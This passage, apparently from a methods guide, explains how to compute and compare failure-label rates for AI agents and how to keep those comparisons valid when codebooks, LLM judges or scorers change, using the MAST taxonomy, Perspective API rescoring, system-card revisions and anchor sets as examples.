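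Sowietzki and colleagues also compare their overall figure for ignored advice, 17.3%, with 1.9% in MAST's data. The first figure appears to be a share of primary labels in failed runs, while the second is a share of all labels in all runs. At 2.5 labels per run, 1.9% of labels would be about 5% of runs. The gap would still be large, but much smaller than the one between the published figures.

Runs without a usable transcript also belong in the table. Sowietzki and colleagues count them as failures when computing the success rate but leave them out of the MAST breakdown. The published figures imply that the breakdown omits about five of the 108 failures with random timing. If all five were verification failures, that category would make up 50% of the failures instead of 47%. Omitting runs matters more when crashes destroy the transcripts, because those runs probably failed in similar ways.

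### Opportunity to fail

An agent can ignore advice only if it receives some. In another of Sowietzki and colleagues' conditions, the system's ordinary coordinating model decided when to consult, and ignored advice was never the primary label. But that model asked for advice only about 60 times, or 0.41 times per run, compared with 2.53 times per run for random timing and 2.78 for ARIA. At the rate seen with random timing, about four cases of ignored advice per 100 consultations, 60 consultations would produce two or three cases on average, and none about 7% of the time.

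The number of consultations does not explain the difference between ARIA and random timing, because ARIA had about 11 cases per 100 consultations. Timing may explain some of it, since more than half of ARIA's consultations came just before the agent delivered its work, when agents ignored advice most often.

To calculate a rate per opportunity, a team divides the number of runs with the label by the number in which the behaviour was possible. Suppose model A meets an error message in 50 of 100 runs and ignores it in 20, while model B meets one in 10 of 100 runs and ignores it in 8. Model A has the higher rate across all runs (20% against 8%), but model B has the higher rate in runs with an error message (80% against 40%). Both rates are useful because an agent partly creates its own opportunities. If model A causes most of its error messages by writing bad commands, the rate per opportunity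 alone would not show that weakness.

The coding form therefore needs a "not possible" option beside "present" and "absent", since a system's design can rule out some failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context. It argues that three MAST labels (lost conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) cannot apply there because they presuppose a shared process. That seems too strong for step repetition, since a single agent can run the same failing command three times, as in the sales import. A zero for step repetition can't be interpreted unless the codebook specifies whether the label covers such cases.

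### Repeated runs and labels that occur together

With *n* independent runs, the standard error of a label's rate *p* is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. Model A's loop rate of 40% in 100 runs has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points.

The interval is wider if the 100 runs are 20 tasks with five runs each, because an agent that loops on a task once is likely to loop on it again. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. With *K* runs per task and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the variance triples and the interval grows to about ±17 points. The 100 runs then give about as much information as 33 runs on different tasks.

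When a benchmark can't be extended with more tasks, running each task several times still helps, but with diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 1. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimated score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

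Results from a single run of each task also depend partly on chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The highest and lowest pass rates from single runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the agent and settings. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation. These are pass rates, but a failure label is also a yes/no result for each run, so a difference of two or three points in a label's rate could easily be noise.

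Analysts should state what they held fixed when they computed an interval. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran an agent three times on each of 26 engineering tasks. When it held the tasks fixed and resampled only the runs, the interval for the mean score was narrow, from 0.305 to 0.326. This interval covers only how much the score would change if the agent repeated those 26 tasks. To cover other tasks of the same kind, the study also resampled the tasks and then the runs within each one.

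Treating labels as independent can give the wrong uncertainty for label shares when labels occur together. If model A's 40 loops and 40 tool errors all fell in the same 40 runs, every resample of runs would give loops exactly 50% of the labels, so the share would have no measured uncertainty. If they fell in 80 different runs, the interval would be about ±11 points. An analyst who treats the 80 labels as independent will report ±11 in both cases, which is too wide in the first. The interval will be too narrow if three verification labels always appear together, because each run that has them adds three labels to that group's share.

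The task-level bootstrap used earlier for kappa deals with both problems, as long as it keeps all the labels on each run together. Its interval does not account for coder errors, which need a separate correction when a language model assigns the labels.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the analyst can compare them task by task. Suppose the loops in the opening example fell as follows:

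| | Model B loops | Model B does not loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model A loops | 18 | 22 |
| Model A does not loop | 2 | 58 |

Only the 24 tasks on which the models differ affect the difference between their rates, which is (22 − 2)/100, or 20 points. If *b* is the number of tasks on which only A loops and *c* the number on which only B does, the standard error is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*.

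The standard error here is √20/100, or 4.5 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 29 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give 8 to 32. Pairing halves the variance without requiring more runs, because both models tend to loop on the same tasks and the correlation between their results is about 0.5. Miller's example with that correlation gives the reduction in variance as a third, but his formula gives half.

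If each model ran every task several times, the analyst subtracts B's loop rate from A's for each task and calculates the standard error from those differences. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to three or more models.

Two methods can have the same success rate but succeed in different runs. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, ARIA and a fixed rule for consulting had equal success rates, but each succeeded in 12 runs where the other failed. With 150 runs per method, the interval for the difference between their rates is about ±6 points even if all the runs are independent, so the data do not show that the methods are equally good.

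When models or systems attempt different tasks, their labels can't be paired, and a difference between them may come from the tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares teams built from one model with mixed teams in its main text, and suggests that agents using the same model share blind spots. Its appendix omits this comparison because the teams answered different questions. The suggestion may be true, but the comparison is poor evidence for it.

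### Testing many labels at once

Comparing two models on each label in a 14-label taxonomy takes 14 tests. If the models are identical, the tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. Comparing five models in pairs on all 14 labels takes 140 tests, which would produce an average of seven false alarms if the models were identical.

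The communication study ran 252 tests, which would produce about 13 false alarms at the 0.05 level if nothing differed. It used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported differences. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its position in the list. The analyst then reports that result and all those before it as differences.

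Suppose the four smallest of 14 p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four positions are about 0.004, 0.007, 0.011 and 0.014, so the team reports only the first two differences as findings, instead of the four it would have reported without the correction.

A team that cares most about one failure, such as deleting data without permission, can choose that failure's rate as the main comparison before looking at the results and test it separately at the usual 5% level. The team can treat unexpected differences in the other labels as hypotheses to test on new runs.

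## Keeping comparisons sound when the taxonomy or the coder changes

When a team codes two models in the same week with the same codebook and coders, a difference between their failure rates reflects the models' behaviour, the tasks or chance. Comparisons over time are less sound because the team may tighten a definition, switch to a newer LLM judge, or give its coders additional files between reports. Any of these changes can alter the failure rate even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

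### What taxonomy drift measures

Reynolds defines taxonomy drift as the share of fixed items whose category changes when a team revises its taxonomy or codebook. For a single yes/no label, the team codes the same *n* transcripts under both versions and calculates

drift = (marks lost + marks gained) / *n*.

This kind of drift has to be measured on the same transcripts. If a model acts differently after an update and coders label the new transcripts differently, the change is in the model's behaviour. Reynolds also limits the measure to revisions presented as preserving the construct. When a company decides that its agents may no longer discard data without asking, it deliberately changes its standard, and the labels should change too. Drift in this sense also requires a change to the written definition, unlike criteria drift, in which a coder's standard changes while the definition stays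 the same.

Several things often change at once between two reports. Each needs its own comparison, with everything else held fixed.

| What changed | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The model tested | A new version of the agent | Both models' transcripts, same tasks, codebook and coder |
| The sample | Harder tasks, or a different mix of systems | Only the tasks and systems that both rounds include |
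| The coder | A new LLM judge | Both judges on the same transcripts with the same codebook |
| The coder's evidence | The judge can now open the agent's files | One judge on the same transcripts, with and without the files |
| The codebook | Re-reading a file no longer counts as repeating a step | One coder on the same transcripts under both versions |

Recording every setting is necessary but, as Reynolds argues, it doesn't show which part of the measurement a change affected. Reynolds has defined drift but not yet measured it, because the taxonomy didn't change during the pilot study.

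A report of drift should include the number of marks lost and gained. If a revision removes a label from 20 of 200 transcripts and adds it to 20 others, drift is 20% but the failure rate stays the same. Drift can also look small for a rare failure even when every mark changes. If a label applies to 2% of transcripts and a revision moves every mark to a different transcript, drift is only 4%.

### The Perspective API

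The Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Researchers have used it since 2017 to measure abuse online and to test how often language models produce offensive text. Jigsaw retrained the model behind it without giving users version numbers and did not announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic output. The service had first scored these prompts before September 2020. By February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had lost the toxic rating and 232 had gained it. The same formula gives a drift of only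 about 10%, even though the set had lost almost half of its toxic prompts.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. For example, the score for the harmless opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. But even an improvement to the scorer means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones.

HELM, a Stanford benchmark that keeps adding models, used the service to score each model's outputs when the model joined, so its table mixed scores from different versions of the service. In April 2023, about six months after HELM's launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank even though their own scores had not changed.

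| Model | Toxic outputs, original score | Toxic outputs, rescored | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 30 | 32 |

Rank 1 is the least toxic. The first model climbed 12 places without generating any new text. Applying the same correction to every score would not have fixed the table, because some scores fell, others barely changed, and the Anthropic model's score rose.

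HELM also used the old scores to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups, which it reports separately. For the Anthropic model, 9.5% of outputs in the toxic group were toxic after rescoring. When Pozzobon and colleagues also re-sorted the prompts by their new scores, the figure rose to 14.0% because the group no longer included the mild prompts. Failure coding runs the same risk when a team reports new labels separately for "hard" and "easy" tasks that it sorted using old labels.

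UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. A researcher who scored a new method then and compared it with UDDIA's published figure would have seen a gain of nearly ten points even if the two methods were equally good.

In all these cases the drift was in a scorer, not a written codebook. Jigsaw could change which texts the service rated as toxic without changing its published definition of toxicity. An LLM judge with a fixed codebook can drift in the same way when its provider updates the model.

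Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on 31 December 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that nobody will then be able to recover or verify its scores. They have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still run a new scorer on the same texts and compare the results. They recommend using this archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. Researchers cannot use it to place a future model in an old ranking, because they will have no way to score that model's outputs with Perspective.

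### Three sets of shares for MAST

The MAST taxonomy has a written codebook, but the three versions of Cemri and colleagues' paper each report a different split of failures among the taxonomy's three groups.

| Version | System design | Misalignment between agents | Task verification | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (March 2025) | 37% | 31% | 31% | About 150, from five systems |
| Second | 42% | 37% | 21% | Over 200, from seven systems |
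| Third (October 2025) | 44% | 32% | 24% | 1,642, from seven systems |

The collection of transcripts and the way of coding them both changed between versions, so the table doesn't support any conclusion about agents, including that they became much better at verification and then slightly worse.

The change in sample alone could have a large effect. The third version includes a balanced subset of 210 transcripts, with 30 from each system. HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supply 43% of that subset but 5% of the full 1,642. These systems fail in distinctive ways. AppWorld often stops too early, OpenManus tends to repeat steps, and HyperAgent often repeats steps and verifies incorrectly. Giving them less weight therefore changes the overall share of each failure type even if every label stays the same. The additions also include 200 runs with CodeLlama, a small older model that may fail differently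 from the others.

The coding changed as well. The diagram in the first version has a label that the final list lacks, and OpenAI's o1 labelled every transcript in the third version. To find out how much the revised taxonomy contributed, one coder would have to label the original 150 or so transcripts under both the first and the final definitions.

Papers also keep quoting old shares after a revision. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026) quotes the second version's figures, eight months after the third replaced them. Elina (September 2026) quotes the third version's figures in *Maat*, a company paper, and specifies that they come from the current revision. Without that detail, a reader comparing the two papers might think that misalignment between agents had dropped by almost five percentage points over the summer.

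### Changed categories and graders in system cards

Developers face the same problem when they publish safety scores for each new model. In the disallowed content categories of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test.

These changes show the risk of matching rows by name. The "hate" row now covers more than it did, so its old and new scores do not belong in one series. The "gore" row continues the old "violence" series under a new name. OpenAI explains both changes and gives scores for three earlier models in the new rows, so readers can compare the four models within the card.

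OpenAI changed how it scores HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. Longer answers have more chances to meet the test's criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. It also updated its implementation of the test and recomputed the earlier models' scores.

| HealthBench score | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before length adjustment | 50.8 | 47.9 | 50.9 |
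| After length adjustment | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.3 Instant appears to be 2.9 points worse than GPT-5.1 Instant before the adjustment, but the two are level after it. If OpenAI had published only the adjusted score for its newest model, readers would have compared it with unadjusted scores in older cards. OpenAI instead printed both rows for every model, so readers can see how the new rule changes the scores.

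OpenAI takes the comparison values in these tables from the latest versions of the earlier models, which may have changed since launch. If GPT-5.3 Instant has different scores in two cards, the cause could be an update to the model, a change in the test, or ordinary variation between runs. OpenAI could separate these causes by saving the model's outputs at launch and running each new grader on them.

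The card for a later release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), generally advises against comparing its results with scores that appear only in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. However, the HealthBench scores and average answer lengths for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant are identical in the two cards, so the HealthBench series continues from one to the other.

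Sometimes the test items have to change. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its standard set of disallowed requests as nearly saturated, because recent models scored close to perfectly on it. Its newer sets consist of difficult conversations from real use. A model would probably score lower on these because the questions are harder. Running at least one model on both the old and new sets shows how large that effect is.

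These cards report how often answers comply with a policy, not how agents fail, but the same methods apply directly to coding agent failures. A team that revises its failure labels can evaluate older models with the new labels and publish the old and new results together.

### Repairing a comparison with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of transcripts that a team recodes whenever it changes the codebook or the coder. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend much the same for benchmarks that keep adding models. Maintainers would rescore a control set of texts each time they add a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control scores have changed.

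Suppose a team reported last year that model A repeated a step in 60 of 200 runs, or 30%. The team has since revised its codebook entry for repetition so that rereading a file no longer counts, but repeating a command with only extra spaces does. Under the new entry, coders mark 45 of 200 runs by model B, or 22.5%. Repetition appears to have fallen by a quarter.

The team then asks the same coders to relabel model A's 200 old transcripts under the new entry.

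| Model A's transcripts | New rule: repeats a step | New rule: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule: repeats a step | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Old rule: does not | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

The revision removed 20 marks and added five, so drift is 25/200, or 12.5%. Model A's rate under the new rule is 22.5%, the same as model B's, which means the apparent fall came entirely from the codebook change.

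This does not prove that the two models are equally good. With 200 runs each, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about ±8 percentage points, even if all the runs are independent. The 7.5-point drop in model A's rate due to the revision is also an estimate, with an interval from about 3 to 12 points.

The team could also apply the old rule to model B. If coders marked 52 of its runs (26%), model B would have a lower rate under the old rule but not the new one, probably because it re-reads files less often. That may be a real difference in behaviour, but the team has already decided that re-reading files isn't a failure.

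Some of the 25 changed labels may come from coder inconsistency rather than the revision. To check, the team can also have the coders relabel part of the anchor set under the old rule. If they change 4% of their labels when the rule stays the same, about eight of the 25 changes could be ordinary inconsistency. These changes tend to cancel out in the failure rate, because a coder who is equally careless both times removes about as many failure marks as they add. But the same changes inflate the drift figure, which counts changes in both directions.

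An LLM judge may have the opposite problem and change too few labels. Reynolds cites a 2026 experiment by Alloula and colleagues in which judges received altered definitions of safety. Following the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the judges changed only 5% on average. When the researchers presented the same rubric as a neutral classification task, the judges were more than twice as responsive. Low drift after a revision can therefore mean that the judge did not apply the new definitions. In the example, a judge that still marked most of the 20 transcripts with re-read files would be applying the old rule under a new version number. The team needs human labels for those transcripts to detect this.

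### Converting old counts

A team with a large archive may not be able to recode all of it. Suppose model A's 200 transcripts are a random sample of 2,000, and coders marked 640 of the 2,000 (32%) under the old rule. In the anchor set, the new rule kept 40 of every 60 old marks and added a mark to five of every 140 unmarked transcripts. The estimate for the archive is then

640 × 40/60 + 1,360 × 5/140 ≈ 475,

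or about 24% of the 2,000.

These conversion rates describe only the transcripts that produced them. If model C also had 60 marks in 200 runs under the old rule, but 50 were for re-reading files, the new rule would keep only 10. With five new marks, model C's rate would be 7.5%, while the conversion from model A would predict 22.5%. Judge error rates can differ between models for the same reason. An anchor set should therefore include transcripts from every model in the series, and the team should check the lost and gained marks for each model separately.

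### When the codebook and the coder change together

If the team had also replaced its LLM judge during the year, recoding once with the new judge and the new codebook would show only their combined effect. Recoding the anchor set in steps, changing either the judge or the codebook at each step, separates the two effects.

| Codebook | Judge | Model A's transcripts marked |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60 |
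| Old | New | 52 |
| New | New | 45 |

The new judge accounts for eight of the 15 lost marks and the new codebook for seven. This split can depend on the order of the steps, because a revision may have a larger effect with a judge that follows instructions more closely. Using the new codebook with the old judge, the fourth combination, tests this. If it gives 55 marks, the revision removes five marks with the old judge and seven with the new one.

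All of this requires access to the old judge. A team that learns its judge will soon be unavailable should run it on the anchor set one last time, as Hartmann and colleagues urge researchers to do with Perspective before the shutdown. They advise saving the date, the threshold and any version information with the scores. If the old judge is already unavailable, the team can still compare its stored labels with those the new judge assigns under the old codebook.

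### Choosing and keeping the anchor transcripts

A random sample of earlier transcripts is the best basis for comparing overall rates. For rare failures, the team can oversample transcripts likely to contain them and weight the results, as it would when measuring agreement.

Choosing only transcripts in which an old model failed would bias later comparisons. A new model can look better on such a set simply because the developer selected the items for the old model's mistakes. OpenAI built the harder test sets in its recent cards around conversations that its existing models handled badly.

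The team needs to store everything the coders used, including files and database states. Otherwise, a later coder will work from less evidence, and the team may mistake any resulting difference in labels for a change in the coder. The team should also mix the anchor transcripts with new ones and hide the earlier labels, so that coders treat both alike. Anchor transcripts shouldn't appear as examples in the codebook or in a judge's prompt.

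Anchor sets become outdated as agents change. Transcripts from a 2024 agent may contain none of the failures that matter in a 2026 agent, so a revision can leave the old labels untouched while changing many new ones. The team can add recent transcripts at each revision and code them under both the old and new versions of the codebook. Recoding the oldest transcripts under the newest codebook is still better than adding up the effects of successive revisions, because if each estimated effect has a margin of error of about five points, the sum of three has a margin of more than eight.

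Teams can also share an anchor set. Without one, two laboratories that publish rates for "repeats a step" may be measuring different things. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, compares this problem to early cholesterol testing. Error and bias in the tests kept researchers from validly comparing populations until a US government programme established a common reference method across more than 500 laboratories.

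### Renamed, merged and split labels

A new version of a taxonomy should come with a mapping that shows what happened to each old label.

| Change | What happens to the old counts |
|---|---|
| New name, same definition | They continue under the new name |
| Two labels become one | They continue if the team kept the labels for each transcript |
| One label becomes several | They continue as a parent category |
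| The boundary moves | They continue only after recoding |
| A label is new | There are none until someone recodes the old transcripts |

When transcripts can have more than one label, the rate for a merged label can't be calculated from the original labels' totals alone. Suppose coders marked "no verification" in 20% of transcripts and "incorrect verification" in 15%, with both in 5%. The merged label applies to 30% of transcripts. A reader with just the two published totals can only work out that the merged rate is between 20% and 35%.

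When a team splits a label, it can keep the old one as a parent category that applies whenever any of the new labels does. Suppose the team divides "repeats a step" into "retries a failed action unchanged" and "redoes finished work". In the 200 anchor transcripts, coders mark the first in 44 and the second in 26, including ten with both. The parent applies to 60 transcripts, or 30%, and the team can compare that rate with earlier rates for the old label. Adding the two new counts would give 70, or 35%, a false increase caused by counting ten transcripts twice. The new labels have no earlier rates for comparison until someone recodes the older transcripts.

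The parent category works only if the new labels together cover what the old label covered. If the new labels applied to just 50 of the anchor transcripts, some old cases would have no label, and the parent's rate would fall for that reason alone. The team should therefore calculate drift for the parent too.

If a team adds the label "false success" in 2026, its table should show "not coded" for 2025 instead of 0%, because nobody looked for false successes in the 2025 transcripts. A new label can also lower the counts for similar labels. Coders who previously put false successes under "incorrect verification" will stop doing so, and that label will become rarer even though the agents verify no better than before.

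### Version numbers and recoding

Each published count should come with the codebook version, the exact coder or judge, the set of transcripts and the coding date. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models. Each of its tasks has a version number. When contributors make a change that breaks comparability, they raise this number and record the date and a description of the change. OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, offers its classifier under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change.

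A three-part version number suits a codebook. The team raises the first part when a definition changes enough to require recoding, the second when it adds a label that doesn't affect the others, and the third when it corrects wording or adds an example. The team can check whether it classified a change correctly by recoding the anchor set. If recoding with a "wording correction" changes far more labels than recoding with the old text, the correction has altered the definition.

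Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra after publishing them on 3 September. Some changes improved Astra's results, and some figures for Anthropic's models got worse. These were benchmark scores and not failure labels, but anyone who quotes a figure from a web page that can change needs to record when they read it. Publishers can help by leaving the old figure beside the new one, with a dated explanation.

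Elina did this after finding a fault in the scoring of Maat, a program that checks what one agent passes to the next and can halt the work. The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved results in all six workflows tested, by 2.9 to 26.5%. An audit after publication showed that three of the scoring programs gave full marks for any early halt, so they counted false alarms as prevented errors.

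Because the transcripts still existed, Elina could rescore all of them without running any model again. A manual review of all 94 halts found 35 false alarms. Once halts without a verified cause counted as failed work, runs with Maat scored lower than runs without it in four of the six workflows. Elina withdrew the claim that Maat improved every workflow and printed the original figures next to the corrected ones. Without the saved transcripts, Elina would have had to repeat the 522 trials or leave the size of the error unknown.

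Recoding 200 transcripts by hand takes about 50 hours at 15 minutes each, so most teams will recode only a sample. An LLM judge checked against human labels can usually relabel the whole archive, which is better than converting old counts.

Revisions need extra caution once a team has seen its results, because the team can write exceptions that happen to excuse its own model. One of Reynolds's test items gives a model two conflicting instructions, then tells it to follow "the previous instruction." The expected response was to ask which one was meant, but two models followed one instruction and the third followed the other. Reynolds now suspects that the expected response was too strict but has seen the models' answers, so people who haven't seen them will decide whether to change it. A team revising a failure label can do the same by giving the disputed definition and some old transcripts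 to coders who don't know which model produced each transcript or how the change would affect the ranking.

### When to break a series

Some changes leave no way to put old and new figures on the same scale. The team should then end the old series and start a new one, without a line joining them on a chart. This is necessary when:

- the team no longer has the old transcripts, and no transcripts carry labels from both versions;
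- the new definition depends on evidence that nobody saved, such as the state of a database at the end of a run;
- the team has changed what it wants to measure and cannot recode the old data;
- the effect of the revision differs so much between models that the anchor set gives no usable conversion for the rest.

A break in one label's trend line doesn't have to interrupt the others. If only the boundary of "repeats a step" changes, the trend line for the rate of "ignored an error message" can continue, as long as coders still apply that label to the anchor set as they did before. But a chart of each label's share of all labels needs a break in every line, because a change in one count changes every share.

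Sometimes the team can recode most models but not all, perhaps because a customer's contract required it to delete some transcripts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark either mark results that can't be updated as outdated or remove them from the current version. Removal is safer for a ranking, since readers will compare the positions even if a note marks some results as outdated. In a historical table, the old figure can stay if it has its own column and version number. In the repetition example, the team would print 30% for model A under the old codebook and 22.5% for both models under the new one. It would leave model B's entry under the old codebook blank if nobody had coded it that way.
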